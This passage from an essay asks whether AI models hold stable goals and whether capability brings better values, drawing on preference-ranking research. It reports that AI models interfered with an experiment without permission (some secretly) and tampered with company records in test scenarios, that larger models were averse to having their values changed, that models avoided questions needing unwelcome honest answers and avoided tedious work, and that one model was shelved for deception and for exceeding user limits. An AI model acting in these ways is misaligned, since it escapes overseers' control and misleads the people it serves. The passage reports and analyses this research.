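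A consistent ranking also isn't yet a goal in Yudkowsky's sense, because a goal leads a mind to act. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first repeated the pairwise choices with seven models and predicted new choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. For one piece of work, this was an outcome the model had ranked high, and for another, one it had ranked low.

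Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, because work written after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Consequences did make a difference when winning would fund something harmful. The models' work then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no such consequence.

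The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though the harmful cause had an effect within the same story. The simplest reading is that the rankings show how a model answers one kind of question, and that present models may have no stable supergoal. If so, neither good nor bad conduct by a model is evidence of what a superintelligence with a fixed aim would do.

### Do they become better?

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, but also more averse to having their own values changed. The second result is what one would expect from the argument for goal preservation, although the models were only ranking descriptions of outcomes, and the researchers saw no sign of active resistance. GPT-4o's preferences were also orderly enough for the researchers to calculate how it traded some lives against others, and the result was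 appalling. They calculated that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues likewise found consistent preferences that nobody would have chosen to build in. All 20 models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Their reported scores imply that models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about six times in seven. More capable models were also more inclined to avoid tedious work.

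Lynch and colleagues tested four successive versions of Claude Opus in two of their scenarios. One involved the founder's fraud. In the other, a research assistant at an AI company objects to an experiment and may interfere with it without permission.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment, out of 20 runs | Tampered with company records, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
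| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 |

The last two versions did better than Opus 4.6, but the versions did not improve steadily. Twenty runs are too few to measure a rate precisely. A result of 8 in 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 22 and 61 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also developed both scenarios partly by trying them on Opus 4.5, which may have made that version look worse.

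The two columns also measure different faults. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, interfered with the experiment in only 3 runs but tampered with the records in 19, apparently because it usually followed instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 interfered in 11 runs and never tampered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them secretly, and tampered in 6. Which of these models has the best values depends on how far an assistant should obey.

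A model can also become more capable while its conduct gets worse. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will keep the underlying model and train it to behave better, so OpenAI evidently expects to improve the model's conduct without sacrificing its ability.

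### Agreement between models

*Utility Engineering* reports that as models grew, their rankings of outcomes became more alike, even when different companies had built them. Armstrong had thought such convergence very unlikely. The result might encourage a moral realist, since the models are perhaps beginning to discover morality.

Mazeika and colleagues suspected that large models agree because they learn from much of the same text. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found that their 20 models ranked types of question in much the same order of preference, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between any two models. Explaining concepts ranked high, while recommending products and making ethical judgements ranked low. There is no obvious reason why discovering moral facts would produce these preferences, so shared text explains them better.

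The same difficulty applies to the models' good conduct. A model that refuses to help with a fraud may do so because it learned from people who condemn fraud, or because its developer rewarded refusals. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues could not test versions of the models from before developers trained them as assistants, so they could not tell which preferences came from which stage of training. Even a comparison with those earlier versions would not remove the influence of human writing. To find out whether intelligence alone leads to good values, researchers would need a highly capable machine that had learned almost nothing from people about right and wrong and that nobody had trained to behave well. Such a machine would resemble the blank slate that Yudkowsky wanted to build in 1998, and building it just to settle the question would be dangerous.
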